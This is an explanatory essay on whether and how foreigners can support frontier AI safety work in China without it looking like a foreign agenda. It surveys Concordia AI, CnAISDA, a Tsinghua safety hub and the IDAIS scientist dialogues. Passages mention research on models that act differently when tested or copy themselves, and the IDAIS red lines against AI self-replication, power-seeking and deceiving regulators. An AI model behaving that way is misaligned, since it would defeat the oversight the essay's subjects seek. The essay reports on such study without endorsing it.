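# How outsiders can support AI safety research in China without making it a foreign agenda

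## What it means for AI safety ideas to arise independently in China

Frontier AI safety is work on severe risks from the most capable general-purpose AI systems. The main risks are catastrophic misuse, such as using a model to make a biological weapon, and loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Scientists in Western countries have warned about these risks for many years. Chinese scientists, companies and government bodies have also taken up the subject, most visibly since 2023. Many people outside China want that work to grow, and some could offer money, expertise or contacts, but they disagree about whether doing so would help.

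A reader of the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site of a movement whose members have long worried about AI catastrophe, asked whether anyone was trying to spread that worry among Chinese engineers and intellectuals. Jackson Wagner replied around April 2025 that the ideas had to arise independently in China, and yet "we paradoxically want to 'help them' independently come up with the ideas". He imagined a large American funder such as Open Philanthropy naively sending millions of dollars to start university safety groups, think tanks and model-testing organisations in China. He thought China's government would see a foreign influence operation aimed at its goals in a high-priority field, and might crack down on the whole notion of Western-style AI safety, leaving things far worse than before.

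This was a guess, and Wagner cited no case of such a crackdown. He also put the word "correctly", with a question mark, before his prediction that the government would see the money as an influence operation. If officials would be right to see it that way, tact and low visibility won't fix the problem, and the arrangement itself has to change. Chinese officials can fairly ask whose interests a foreign safety grant serves. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, a May 2026 article by a participant in Track II dialogues (unofficial talks between experts of different countries), gives one reason for suspicion. If Washington makes American companies submit their strongest models for review before release, those companies slow down and Chinese ones catch up, so Washington has a reason to want China to slow down as well.

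The other half of Wagner's premise, that Chinese people still had to come up with the ideas, was already doubtful when he wrote. *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* (Tomás B., 2025) had started a similar argument on the forum LessWrong, where Wagner asked where China's equivalents of the American and British AI safety institutes were, and which notable Chinese scientists had spoken publicly about extreme risks. A Chinese counterpart to the institutes had launched two months earlier, and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, had co-written a warning in 2023 that mentioned human extinction. Another commenter, Mitchell Porter, replied with a May 2024 report, which put Chinese output at nearly 15 technical papers a month on frontier AI safety. Wagner accepted that some Chinese researchers shared the concern but thought they were mostly echoing Western ideas. Even if he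 was right about that, the practical question was now whether to support people who already had their own reasons for working on AI safety, rather than how to introduce the idea.

### Origin, control and motive

"Independently" in Wagner's wish can mean three things, and work can be independent in one sense but not the others. Independence of origin concerns where an idea came from, independence of control concerns who decides what work is done, and independence of motive concerns whether the work would continue without foreign support. Read strictly, without these distinctions, the wish is self-defeating, because a laboratory that exists only because of a foreign grant did not arise independently, and one that did arise independently did not need the grant.

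A hypothetical laboratory at a university in Hangzhou has ten researchers, who study whether language models behave better when they can tell that someone is testing them. The director picked up the question from papers written in California and London, so the laboratory is not independent in origin. It is independent in control, because the director chooses the projects and the university appoints the director and answers for the results. Its motive is less clear, because a foreign foundation pays four of the ten salaries. If the grant stopped, the university would keep the other six researchers, because a Chinese company wants their tests, and the four would probably leave to build models.

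Now suppose the foundation asks to approve each year's topics. The origin of the idea and the size of the grant stay the same, but much of the control moves abroad. Or suppose the university takes over the four salaries and the foundation leaves. The work no longer depends on foreign support, even though the original question came from California.

The crackdown Wagner fears has much more to do with control and motive than with where ideas come from. Scientists ordinarily build on foreign ideas, and there is decent evidence that Chinese institutions can tolerate this in AI safety. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) reported that Chinese technical papers on frontier safety often built on work from Western universities. It also described a 2021 paper co-written by Wen Gao, the director of a major Chinese AI laboratory, on the danger that an AI system might improve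 itself until it far surpassed human abilities. Sheehan noted that the paper's arguments were not especially novel. Three years later, Gao still sat on several high-level government advisory bodies. Because Gao is senior, his case doesn't prove that a junior researcher could borrow as freely, but it is evidence against the view that foreign origin alone makes an idea unacceptable.

This kind of borrowing doesn't need a foreign sponsor either. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* draws on Sheehan's research to describe how Chinese academics, journalists and company researchers follow international debates and bring ideas from them into the regulatory process. These readers choose which ideas to take, so the ideas can come from abroad while control over their use stays in China.

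Motive is harder to observe. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a survey of public statements, draws mostly on Chinese-language sources, many of them speeches given to exclusively Chinese audiences and not promoted in English. Scientists who were feigning concern to impress foreign donors would presumably have spoken where those donors could hear them. This is evidence against one suspect motive, but it can't show which projects would survive losing foreign partners or money. Governments have mixed motives too. Sheehan noted that when China sent a vice minister to Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023 and signed the declaration there, its officials had other reasons to attend, including a fear that other countries would shut China out of international rule-making.

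Separating the three senses of independence resolves most of the paradox. An outsider can publish a method for testing models, and a Chinese laboratory can adopt it, without the outsider deciding anything or paying anyone. Such help makes the work less independent in its origin, but not in who directs or funds it.

Foreign funding remains a real difficulty. Funders can gain control over research without giving orders, because applicants learn what a funder likes and propose more of it. Officials who see a foreign payment also can't tell whether the researcher would have done the same work without it, so even a scientist with entirely personal reasons may look hired. The problem is worst early in field-building, which means creating the jobs, training, funding and institutions that let a research subject sustain itself. At that stage, the field may depend on a foreign grant that a mature field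 could do without, and a foreign label could do the most damage. Chinese law also limits foreign funding.

### One word for safety and security

"AI safety" can also refer to different ideas. The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety" and "security", and Sheehan warns that it often blurs extreme risks from AI together with cybersecurity and the policing of politically sensitive content.

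Suppose an American researcher and an official from the Cyberspace Administration of China, China's main internet regulator, agree at a workshop that every large model should pass an *anquan* evaluation before release. Both go home satisfied, though they have agreed on very little. The American is thinking of tests for whether the model deceives its testers or would help someone make a pathogen. The official may be thinking of the evaluations that Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes already require. According to Sheehan, those evaluations were meant to prevent the spread of content that was politically sensitive or that infringed citizens' economic or social rights.

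At the Track II talks that Geopolitechs describes, Chinese participants concentrated on topics such as content compliance, filing models with regulators and American chip restrictions, while the Americans mostly wanted to discuss catastrophic risks and the loss of control over AI agents. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) is harsher about the difference. It calls key parts of the Chinese state's conception of AI safety "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies" and cites standards from the internet regulator as an example.

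In official texts, however, *anquan* does not always mean censorship. In July 2024 the Communist Party's leadership called for China to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan inferred from the clause's position that it probably referred to large-scale threats to the public. It followed food and drug safety and the monitoring of biological hazards in a passage about disasters and emergency response, while a separate section dealt with content made by generative AI. It was less clear which threats the leadership meant. An official explainer mentioned jobs and privacy, whereas an article in the party newspaper *People's Daily* called for research into "frontier safety technology".

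The ambiguity of *anquan*, which can mean "safety" or "security", is old. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) of a Chinese think tank's white paper has "security" in its English title, but the text refers to Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which are clearly about safety. Chinese policy advisers also like to cite a party saying that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security, so a person can even argue for building AI faster in the name of *anquan*. The Chinese term for loss of control, *shikong* (失控), is narrower and less ambiguous. A foreign funder who wants to know what a Chinese "AI safety" programme does would learn more from its list of tests than from its name.

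### The main Chinese bodies

Five organisations come up repeatedly in arguments about outside help, and they differ a good deal in their closeness to the state.

- Concordia AI (安远) is a social enterprise in Beijing and Singapore that works on AI safety and governance; its founder, Brian Tse, discussed the Chinese field in Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China*.
- The China AI Safety and Development Association, or CnAISDA, is a network of existing institutions that launched in February 2025 as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes.
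- Shanghai AI Lab is a state-backed laboratory that builds models and also runs a large AI safety programme.
- The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, or CAICT, is a think tank under the industry ministry.
- TC260 is the national technical committee that writes China's cybersecurity and AI safety standards.

CnAISDA illustrates why the labels "foreign" and "home-grown" rarely fit on their own. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces it to the concerns of a small group of Chinese scientists in the late 2010s, followed by years of manoeuvring by well-placed advocates who took part in international discussions of frontier risks while also responding to domestic priorities. Its leading figures include Yao, the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying and the government adviser Xue Lan. Its Chinese backers presented it at a summit in France, according to *AI Safety in China #19*,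 a Concordia AI newsletter. The model for such an institute came partly from abroad, but it would be unreasonable to describe Yao, Fu and Xue as working to a foreign agenda.

80,000 Hours' career guide *China-related AI safety and governance* notes that the 2025 version of TC260's AI safety governance framework acknowledges loss of human control and the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* cites an official at the national computer emergency centre who described the framework as in line with global trends and helpful to multilateral cooperation. The official Chinese use of *anquan* therefore already covers at least some of what foreign researchers mean by "safety".

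### Why outsiders care, and where they disagree

Chinese developers build some of the world's strongest AI models, so the precautions they take matter to people everywhere. In May 2026 Geopolitechs collected several estimates of how far they were behind the leading American developers. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind, and the research group Epoch AI put the average lag at about seven months. Dario Amodei, who runs the American developer Anthropic, guessed that Chinese developers were six to twelve months behind his company's Mythos model. The gap was wider on expert-level tasks than in everyday use, and such estimates quickly go out of date. Still, a lag of months means that a dangerous ability that first appears in America is likely to appear in China soon afterwards.

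80,000 Hours points out that a country that slows down to reduce a global risk bears all the disadvantages of slowing but gets only part of the benefit. Each country will therefore tend to do too little unless others do their share. The same guide warns that in this area one person who acts alone and misjudges the situation can harm everyone else. Wagner's imaginary funder, who has a very large budget, is an example of such a person.

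There are roughly five answers to what outsiders should do:

- Back institutions under domestic ownership, where Chinese people and institutions set the agenda and answer for the results, whoever first had the idea.
- Hold dialogues in which Chinese and foreign scientists work out together what they think the dangers are.
- Publish convincing evidence of the risks, and have foreign companies and governments take the precautions they recommend to others.
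- Pay for training, fellowships and jobs, because a research subject can't last without people who can make a living in it.
- Stay out, on the grounds that even careful help may taint the work or serve foreign interests.

Some people hold several of these views at once, and an advocate of dialogue may also support fellowships. Much of the disagreement is about facts. If Chinese concern about AI safety grew mainly from Chinese scientists' own reading and judgement, outsiders may have less to add than they imagine, and less power to undermine it. The case for staying out depends heavily on the belief that a foreign label does harm, which people assert far more often than they test. If the label does do harm, disclosure becomes a harder question, because hidden help could look much worse than open help if it later came to light. People also disagree about what is lost or gained when Chinese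 institutions rework a safety idea to fit their own beliefs and purposes. Foreign ideas have arrived in China before, so it should be possible to check which took hold and whether foreign backing had much to do with it.

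## The case for Chinese ownership

People who favour domestic ownership want outsiders to help when Chinese institutions ask them to. Their argument is mostly practical. A foreign foundation can't buy the advantages of a well-placed Chinese professor, who can talk to the officials who write the rules, can warn about extinction without looking like an agent of Washington, and will probably still be in Beijing in ten years.

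Access matters because academics carry many policy ideas into China's government. *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), which draws on dozens of interviews, describes professors as main channels for such ideas and frequent advisers to senior leaders. Companies have even closer contact with the state. Nathan Labenz, an American podcaster who spent two weeks in China in July 2026, reported in Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* that AI companies deal with the Cyberspace Administration of China weekly and sometimes daily. He promised his contacts anonymity, so readers can't check his sources.

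Andrew Yao is the best example of legitimacy. In 2024 Xi Jinping publicly praised his scientific work in a letter. That July Yao told the World AI Conference in Shanghai, China's main AI event, that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". If a foreign guest had given the same warning, some listeners would have wondered whose interests it served, but Yao is much harder to suspect of serving foreign interests.

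Foreign support also depends on foreign politics. Singer and colleagues recount that the United States committed $11 million to an international network of AI safety institutes and routed $3.8 million of it through its Agency for International Development, which the next administration largely dismantled. The founding director of the American institute resigned soon after the change of president, and the Commerce Department later removed "safety" from the institute's name. Chinese institutions can lose interest too, but American elections don't usually determine whether a laboratory at a Chinese university stays open.

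### How local work reaches companies

Advocates of domestic ownership have a fairly specific mechanism in mind:

1. A local organisation supplies something that Chinese institutions already want. An official preparing for a summit needs an account in Chinese of what other countries are doing. A laboratory that is about to release a model needs tests, and a standards committee needs a draft from someone who has read the foreign versions.
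2. The organisation does the work jointly with a state-backed body. The partner adds its name, engineers and contacts, and changes whatever doesn't suit it.
3. The result enters a standard, a testing scheme or an industry pledge. Companies pay attention because they need good relations with the body behind it.

The history of company safety pledges fits the last two steps quite well. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI developers from several countries promised to write safety frameworks, which set risk thresholds and specify what the company will do on reaching them. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at the time. That December, the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a consortium guided by China's industry ministry, released its own version, and seventeen Chinese companies signed, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*,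 by the same researchers as the Carnegie paper, notes that the Chinese pledges closely mirror the Seoul ones.

Signing a commitment takes little effort, so the follow-up matters more. In July 2025 CAICT, which provides the alliance's secretariat, led the release of an expanded version with new clauses on international cooperation and frontier risks. The journalist 汪 (2025) wrote in *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* that CAICT planned to work with the signatories on disclosing and testing what they had done. In 2026 CAICT invited companies to register their models for assessments in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publicise the results, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* in ChinAI, a newsletter of translations from Chinese.

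This is a route into company practice, although the certificates may not cover the risks that foreign researchers care about most. Singer and colleagues found that Chinese state-backed bodies test for anything from outputs that harm China's national image to advice on making dangerous chemicals, and that the quality of the tests is sometimes unclear. Participation is also uneven. DeepSeek signed the first Chinese pledge but not the second. None of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them when AI Frontiers published its article in 2025, and Labenz still counted their missing frameworks as a failure in mid-2026. Compliance was also patchy among signatories from other countries.

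### Concordia AI

Concordia AI, a social enterprise founded by Brian Tse, is the obvious candidate for the local organisation in this mechanism. It publishes an annual report on AI safety in China, a newsletter, a searchable database of Chinese safety papers and research groups, and a website that scores models for risk in Chinese and English. Kwan Yee Ng, who works at Concordia, helped write the *International AI Safety Report*, the scientific assessment that the British government commissioned after its 2023 summit. Concordia therefore has first-hand knowledge of the foreign debate, which gives Chinese institutions that want to follow that debate a reason to work with it.

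Concordia AI also brings people together. According to the *Special Edition* of its newsletter, it hosted the AI Safety and Governance Forum at the 2025 World AI Conference. Premier Li Qiang opened the conference, which the newsletter describes as having strong political backing. A place on the programme doesn't amount to official endorsement of everything speakers say, but it lets a small organisation put frontier risks in front of officials and companies at an event they were going to attend anyway. Few foreign groups could arrange that for themselves.

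The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework shows the second step of the mechanism. Shanghai AI Lab published it with Concordia during the same conference. AI Frontiers describes it as a detailed process for monitoring and managing risks from frontier systems. The two organisations also published an analysis that used the framework to assess Chinese and foreign models. Chinese evaluators had previously done little on strategic deception by models, on AI systems that do AI research on their own, or on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the findings brought Chinese work closer to British and American evaluations in both the risks covered and the methods used.

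Shanghai AI Lab had its own reasons to take part. A year earlier its director, Zhou Bowen, had proposed the "45-degree line", the principle that a model's safety should rise in step with its capability. Applying that principle requires a way to measure safety, and a detailed risk framework is a natural next step. Concordia presumably contributed its knowledge of foreign frameworks, while the laboratory had the engineers and the standing of a state-backed institution. The laboratory ran its tests with Inspect, evaluation software made by Britain's AI Security Institute. By making the software available, the institute helped a Chinese safety project that it had neither chosen nor paid for.

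The third step is less certain here. Shanghai AI Lab can apply the framework to its own models, but it can't make Alibaba or DeepSeek adopt it. The lab also builds the kind of system the framework is meant to restrain, which gives it both expertise and a conflict of interest.

Concordia's finances are harder to judge than its work. "Social enterprise" describes a purpose more than a legal form. China has no separate national category for social enterprises, which generally register as companies or non-profit organisations, so the label doesn't show where Concordia's money comes from. If most of it comes from Chinese clients' fees, the work would probably continue whatever foreigners did. If foreign grants cover most of its salaries, Concordia is like the imaginary Hangzhou laboratory with four foreign-funded researchers, but even more dependent on foreign money. A breakdown of its income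 into Chinese fees, Chinese donations and foreign money would largely show how dependent it is.

### CnAISDA

The China AI Safety and Development Association has far more prominent people behind it than Concordia does. Fu Ying, Yao and Xue Lan all have posts at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Xue advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has briefed the UN Security Council on AI and sits on a national committee on AI governance. Each of them had a position and a public record on AI before the association existed. Fu led work on a set of AI principles as early as 2019, and in 2021 an advisory body chaired by Xue published ethical norms calling for AI to remain under human control.

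They lacked an institution that could deal with its foreign equivalents. Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes in November 2023, at the Bletchley Park summit. Singer and colleagues found no immediate sign of a Chinese one until June 2024, when the American physicist Max Tegmark spoke on a panel at a Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence conference and several Chinese panellists responded with enthusiasm for the idea. The following month the Communist Party's leadership called for AI safety oversight, which some took as a sign that senior leaders might care about frontier risks.

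Several groups then seemed to be bidding to become China's institute. New bodies appeared in Beijing and Shanghai, and people set up websites claiming to represent a Chinese institute. Zeng had already announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June, and in September he showed a slide at the United Nations that named a national research network for AI development and safety. Months passed without an official announcement. In November, ten founding members of the international network of institutes met in San Francisco. China wasn't among them, although individual Chinese experts joined some of the meetings.

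DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) listed eight constituent bodies when CnAISDA finally appeared, just before the Paris summit of February 2025:

- three technical research institutes, namely Shanghai AI Lab, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation;
- two institutes that sit under the industry ministry, CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development;
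- Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute.

The list left out the Beijing safety institute that Zeng directs, though CnAISDA's website features Zeng. That looks like a compromise between rivals, and it helps explain why the association is a network. A network let the government raise the standing of several groups without yet choosing one winner, which a new agency would have forced it to do. Canada, France and India had also divided the work among existing institutions.

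This arrangement left CnAISDA with little capacity of its own. In mid-2025 it seemed to have no dedicated staff, research teams or budget, and its website was only in English. Several of its members test models, but the association itself doesn't. Britain, by contrast, gave its institute £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff.

An English-only website makes sense for an organisation whose main job is to represent China abroad. Singer and colleagues think the government backed it mainly to join global discussions. These were increasingly held among safety institutes, outside the United Nations system that Beijing usually prefers, and a country without an institute had trouble taking part. The arrangement also placed no binding safety requirements on Chinese developers while the leadership was trying to revive economic growth. The organisation's name puts "safety" before "development"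 in English and after it in Chinese, which suits both audiences.

None of this makes the founders insincere. The document that CnAISDA presented in Paris proposed early warning thresholds for AI systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks. In her newspaper article about the launch, Fu defended open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, on the grounds that openness makes problems easier to find. Many foreign safety researchers dislike this position, and Fu directly disagreed with Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian Turing Award winner who led the *International AI Safety Report*. Someone working to a foreign safety agenda would be very unlikely to choose that argument for an article about the launch.

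CnAISDA's public activity since then has mostly stayed diplomatic. In July 2025 it hosted a plenary at the World AI Conference, where the expanded company pledges came out and four Turing Award winners appeared, including Yao, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. Huo Fupeng, who runs a centre under China's powerful economic planning commission, gave an address, which is decent evidence of official support. A year later the association organised an evening meeting on evaluating frontier AI, setting standards and protecting critical infrastructure, according to Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026). The security centre that Fu leads at Tsinghua was one of the co-hosts.

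### The Tsinghua hub

In July 2026, shortly before that year's World AI Conference, Tsinghua University's College of AI launched an AI safety hub. According to the university's Chinese news list for 21 July, the launch ceremony was also an international academic symposium. The hub is listed there as 清智人工智能安全枢纽, roughly the "Qingzhi AI Safety Hub". The first character is also the first in Tsinghua's name, and the second comes from the word for intelligence. Unlike CnAISDA's name, the hub's name does not include "development".

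Labenz attended the launch and found no English-language coverage of it afterwards. Speakers repeatedly named Constellation, in Berkeley, and the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) as models for the hub. Both are workplaces shared by safety researchers from different organisations. The speakers counted about sixteen such hubs worldwide and hoped to join the best of them by sending students abroad and hosting foreign residents in Beijing. In their slides, they credited earlier research by British and American groups, including Apollo Research, METR and the UK AI Security Institute.

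Speakers at Tsinghua, one of China's most prestigious universities, held up Californian and British institutions as models in front of visitors, and the university then advertised the event on its website. On Wagner's original theory, this should have been risky. The organisers evidently saw no need to hide the foreign inspiration, though this is only one event, and Tsinghua can take liberties that a provincial college couldn't.

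The college already had foreign contacts to build on. Its dean, Yao, helped start a series of international meetings of scientists on AI safety in 2023. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* reports that the fifth was held in London in 2026, and that delegates from the Safe AI Forum met experts from the college. The hub's founding board includes a European professor who is moving to Beijing, and who will have some say in how the hub develops as a colleague inside a Chinese university rather than as a funder approving projects from abroad.

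### How independent the three are

| | Origin: where did the idea come from? | Control: who decides what work is done? | Motive: would it continue without foreign support? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concordia AI | Mixed, with heavy use of foreign risk research | Its own leaders, and Shanghai AI Lab on joint work | Unclear without knowing who pays |
| CnAISDA | A British and American model, joined to concerns that Chinese scientists already had | Chinese institutions under state supervision | Probably, but it needs foreign counterparts |
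| Tsinghua hub | An openly foreign model | Tsinghua, with a European on the founding board | Too new to tell, though Tsinghua has ample reason to continue |

None of the three had a strictly independent origin, but Chinese people or institutions mostly control each one. If foreign origin were enough to discredit safety work in China, all three should be in trouble by now.

The case is weakest in the motive column, and CnAISDA is unusual there. It has little or no budget for a foreigner to fund, so nobody could buy it in the way Wagner imagined. But its main purpose is to talk to other countries' institutes. If those institutes closed or refused to meet it, the Chinese government would have much less reason to keep it going. Foreign governments therefore have some influence over CnAISDA, even though they fund none of it.

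### Dependence on the state

Research without foreign funders still depends on others for money and permission. In China that usually means the state, or a university that answers to it. DigiChina noted that all of CnAISDA's constituent bodies are subject to state supervision. University presidents are generally Communist Party officials, and Singer and colleagues conclude that research priorities therefore stay in line with national objectives.

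Such a system favours people with credentials. Labenz points out that the Western field grew largely out of small non-profits, where a few eccentric people persuaded a wealthy patron to fund an unpopular idea for a decade. China has no comparable sector, so academics on conventional career tracks do most of the research. They need publications and promotions, and have good reason to avoid subjects that might embarrass their university. Labenz asked a professor who had published extensively on AI safety whether people there read *AI 2027*, a widely discussed American scenario about a race to superhuman AI. The professor replied that it was "too political".

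A Chinese researcher with an odd idea and no doctorate would struggle in this system. Unusual people with patient backers produced many of the field's important early ideas, so this is a serious loss if the most important ones are still to come. It matters less if the main task now is testing models and writing standards, which large institutions do well.

The effect on research questions is more mixed. In November 2026 Huazhong University of Science and Technology and Alibaba agreed to set up a joint centre for frontier AI security. 钛媒体's *华中科技大学与阿里巴巴联合成立AI前沿安全研究中心* lists the centre's first nine projects, which cover attacking and defending large models, the security of AI agents and devices, software security, and data privacy. All of this work is useful to a large technology company, and some of it may help prevent misuse, but none of the four areas is specifically about loss of control.

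State-backed research also includes more speculative work. The Chinese Academy of Sciences leads a Beijing laboratory for AI safety and "superalignment", a term the American developer OpenAI popularised for keeping AI systems much more capable than humans in line with human wishes. The city unveiled the laboratory as part of an official group of institutions for AI safety governance, according to Beijing Normal University's *The Beijing Key Laboratory of AI Safety and Super Alignment was established*. Chinese researchers have also published on models that copy themselves and models that behave differently when they detect a test. According to Concordia's database, Chinese output on frontier safety rose from a couple of papers a month in 2023 to 50 to 60 a month by mid-2026. So the approved questions include many that foreign safety researchers would have picked.

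The state's influence probably matters more for conclusions about policy, such as whether to release open models. Officials and researchers told Labenz, or gave him the impression, that releasing them was tolerable partly because the authorities could get a dangerous one taken down inside China. He thought this overlooked the rest of the world, where no government has that power and copies would be permanent. CnAISDA's most prominent spokesperson has defended open models, and several leading Chinese companies depend on them. An academic who argued that China should stop releasing its strongest models would be challenging a national strength and would have few independent institutions to turn to for support.

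Private companies offer a partial alternative to foreign grants and government posts, because they can live on customers' fees. *Trustworthiness key battleground in next phase of AI devt*, an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes Dong Yinpeng, chief scientist of the Chinese third-party safety company Fangcun AI, warning that some models can already carry out attacks autonomously and might come to threaten critical infrastructure. But a company like Fangcun AI will mainly study what customers want tested, and it still has to operate under the same government.

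### Why advocates accept the cost

Defenders of domestic ownership can concede nearly all of this and still argue that only bodies with official standing can change what Chinese companies do. By Labenz's account, the government kept Chinese companies from launching their chatbots for about six months in 2023 while it wrote standards. AI services still need provincial and then national approval. An independent foreign-funded institute could publish bolder research than CAICT does, but it couldn't delay a launch, and companies could ignore its advice without consequence.

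The lack of company frameworks may support this view. Labenz's best guess was that Chinese companies and officials see standard-setting as the government's job, and that a company would be overstepping if it published its own rules. If he is right, foreign campaigners who press DeepSeek or Zhipu to copy an American company's safety policy are pressing the wrong institution. They would do better to hope that CAICT or TC260, the national committee for AI safety standards, adopts the same tests.

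The weak point is that those with the power to change practice have not necessarily used it against catastrophic risks. China's regulators have shown that they will delay products over content and social harms, but there is much less evidence that concern about loss of control has stopped or slowed a Chinese model. CnAISDA's founders have excellent access to China's leadership, but Singer and colleagues judge that the leadership still puts AI development and economic growth first, and that the association's outlook is a minority position within Chinese AI policy.

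Whether domestic ownership is the best approach therefore depends partly on how the party leadership will respond as the risks become more obvious. If it would act on good advice, well-connected advisers are worth more than a larger number of independent critics. If it would keep putting growth first, advisers who depend on its goodwill may find it hard to object strongly enough. The leadership's April 2025 study session on AI, which called for systems of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, gives some support to the more hopeful view. China had no binding frontier safety requirements when CnAISDA began, which supports the less hopeful one.

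Outsiders can still contribute under domestic ownership, mostly at the invitation of Chinese institutions. They can publish tools as good as Inspect, or test models jointly, as Singapore has done with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. American partners can do less, because in March 2025 the US government put the academy on its Entity List, which bars organisations under American jurisdiction from trading with it or transferring technology to it. Non-commercial contact remains legal, but in a technical field it isn't always clear what is allowed, so a cautious university lawyer may well advise against a joint project that both groups of scientists want.

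## The case for dialogue between scientists

A conversation is easier to arrange than a joint project, and it doesn't oblige either side to hand over technology. Advocates of scientific dialogue expect respected Chinese scientists to spend a few days testing the arguments about AI risk with foreign peers and to reject some of them. They expect these scientists to then present the remaining arguments at home, in Chinese and in their own names, to officials and companies that would discount the same words from a foreigner. The outsiders influence who meets and what they discuss, but they have no say in what the Chinese participants conclude or whom they tell.

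Fu Ying's career fits this theory about as well as anyone's, although she is a diplomat and not a scientist. *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (Fu and Allen, 2020) describes unofficial talks on military AI that the two had helped lead since October 2019. In March 2024 she signed a joint statement with Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton on capabilities that no AI system should have. By early 2025 she was a leading figure in CnAISDA. The meetings may not have changed her mind, since she was already working on AI principles in 2019. Her public disagreement with Bengio over open models shows that they didn't make her a spokesperson for her foreign colleagues either.

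### How a Track II meeting works

Usually one institution on each side convenes the meeting and chooses its own team. In the longest-running American–Chinese series on AI, the conveners are the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), which Fu founded. According to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, the Berggruen Institute, an American think tank, and the Minderoo Foundation, an Australian charity, funded the series, and the teams met in neutral countries. The first round, however, took place in Beijing.

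Participants speak for themselves, even when everyone knows they used to work in government. Colin Kahl, who moderated a public event about the talks for Brookings (2025), was the Pentagon's head of policy under President Biden. Another unofficial dialogue produced recommendations on AI and biology, which INHR/CNAS (2025) published with the typical disclaimer that members took part as individuals and didn't necessarily all agree with the text. Many such meetings also follow the Chatham House rule, under which people may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. These conventions let a professor suggest a compromise and find out whether the other side would reject it, without committing a government to it.

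Some meetings end with a joint statement. According to Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research, participants at a 2024 meeting in Venice spent the first day discussing early warning thresholds, safety institutes, verification and international governance, and then based their statement on those discussions. Everyone who signs has to be able to defend the text at home, so a demand that one important participant can't accept will probably become vaguer or disappear.

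Translation adds another step where errors can go uncaught. The signatories of a 2026 statement from London warned in English that trillions of dollars and millions of lives were at stake. The official Chinese version, which appears in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), gives the figures as hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives.

After the meeting, participants speak or write to the officials they already advise, and they rarely publish what they said. A cabinet adviser such as Xue Lan has a much more direct route to officials than a junior researcher whose only contact is a dean. Outsiders can see the articles and public events that follow, but usually not the briefings, on which the whole theory depends.

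### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The best-known meetings on catastrophic AI risk are the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua started them in 2023 with Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Half the founders are Chinese, but the organiser, the Safe AI Forum, is American. According to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI*, it began in 2023 as a project of FAR.AI, an AI safety research group, and later became a separate non-profit.

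The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists grants of $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026 for the dialogues. These grants are one American charity's share of the budget, and the listing doesn't show how much the Chinese hosts pay.

The first meeting took place in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, shortly before the Bletchley summit. The signatories warned that AI might pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades. Their requests were still general. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* records that they wanted governments to prevent the worst outcomes, restrain reckless competition and create an international process for coordination.

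The second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, produced something much more specific. The Safe AI Forum held it with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13* counted 24 signatories, including Fu, Xue, the academy's leaders and British government officials. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out five things that no AI system should do:

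- copy or improve itself without human approval;
- seek power unduly;
- help people build weapons of mass destruction;
- carry out serious cyberattacks on its own;
- deceive its designers or regulators about its ability to do any of these.

In September 2024 the scientists met in Venice, with the Berggruen Institute as co-host, and turned to enforcement. They called AI safety a "global public good" and asked states to support safety institutes, emergency planning and independent research on verification. According to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, they also wanted developers to show their own national authorities that a system wouldn't cross the red lines agreed in Beijing. Noema also published a proposal to make market access conditional on meeting global standards.

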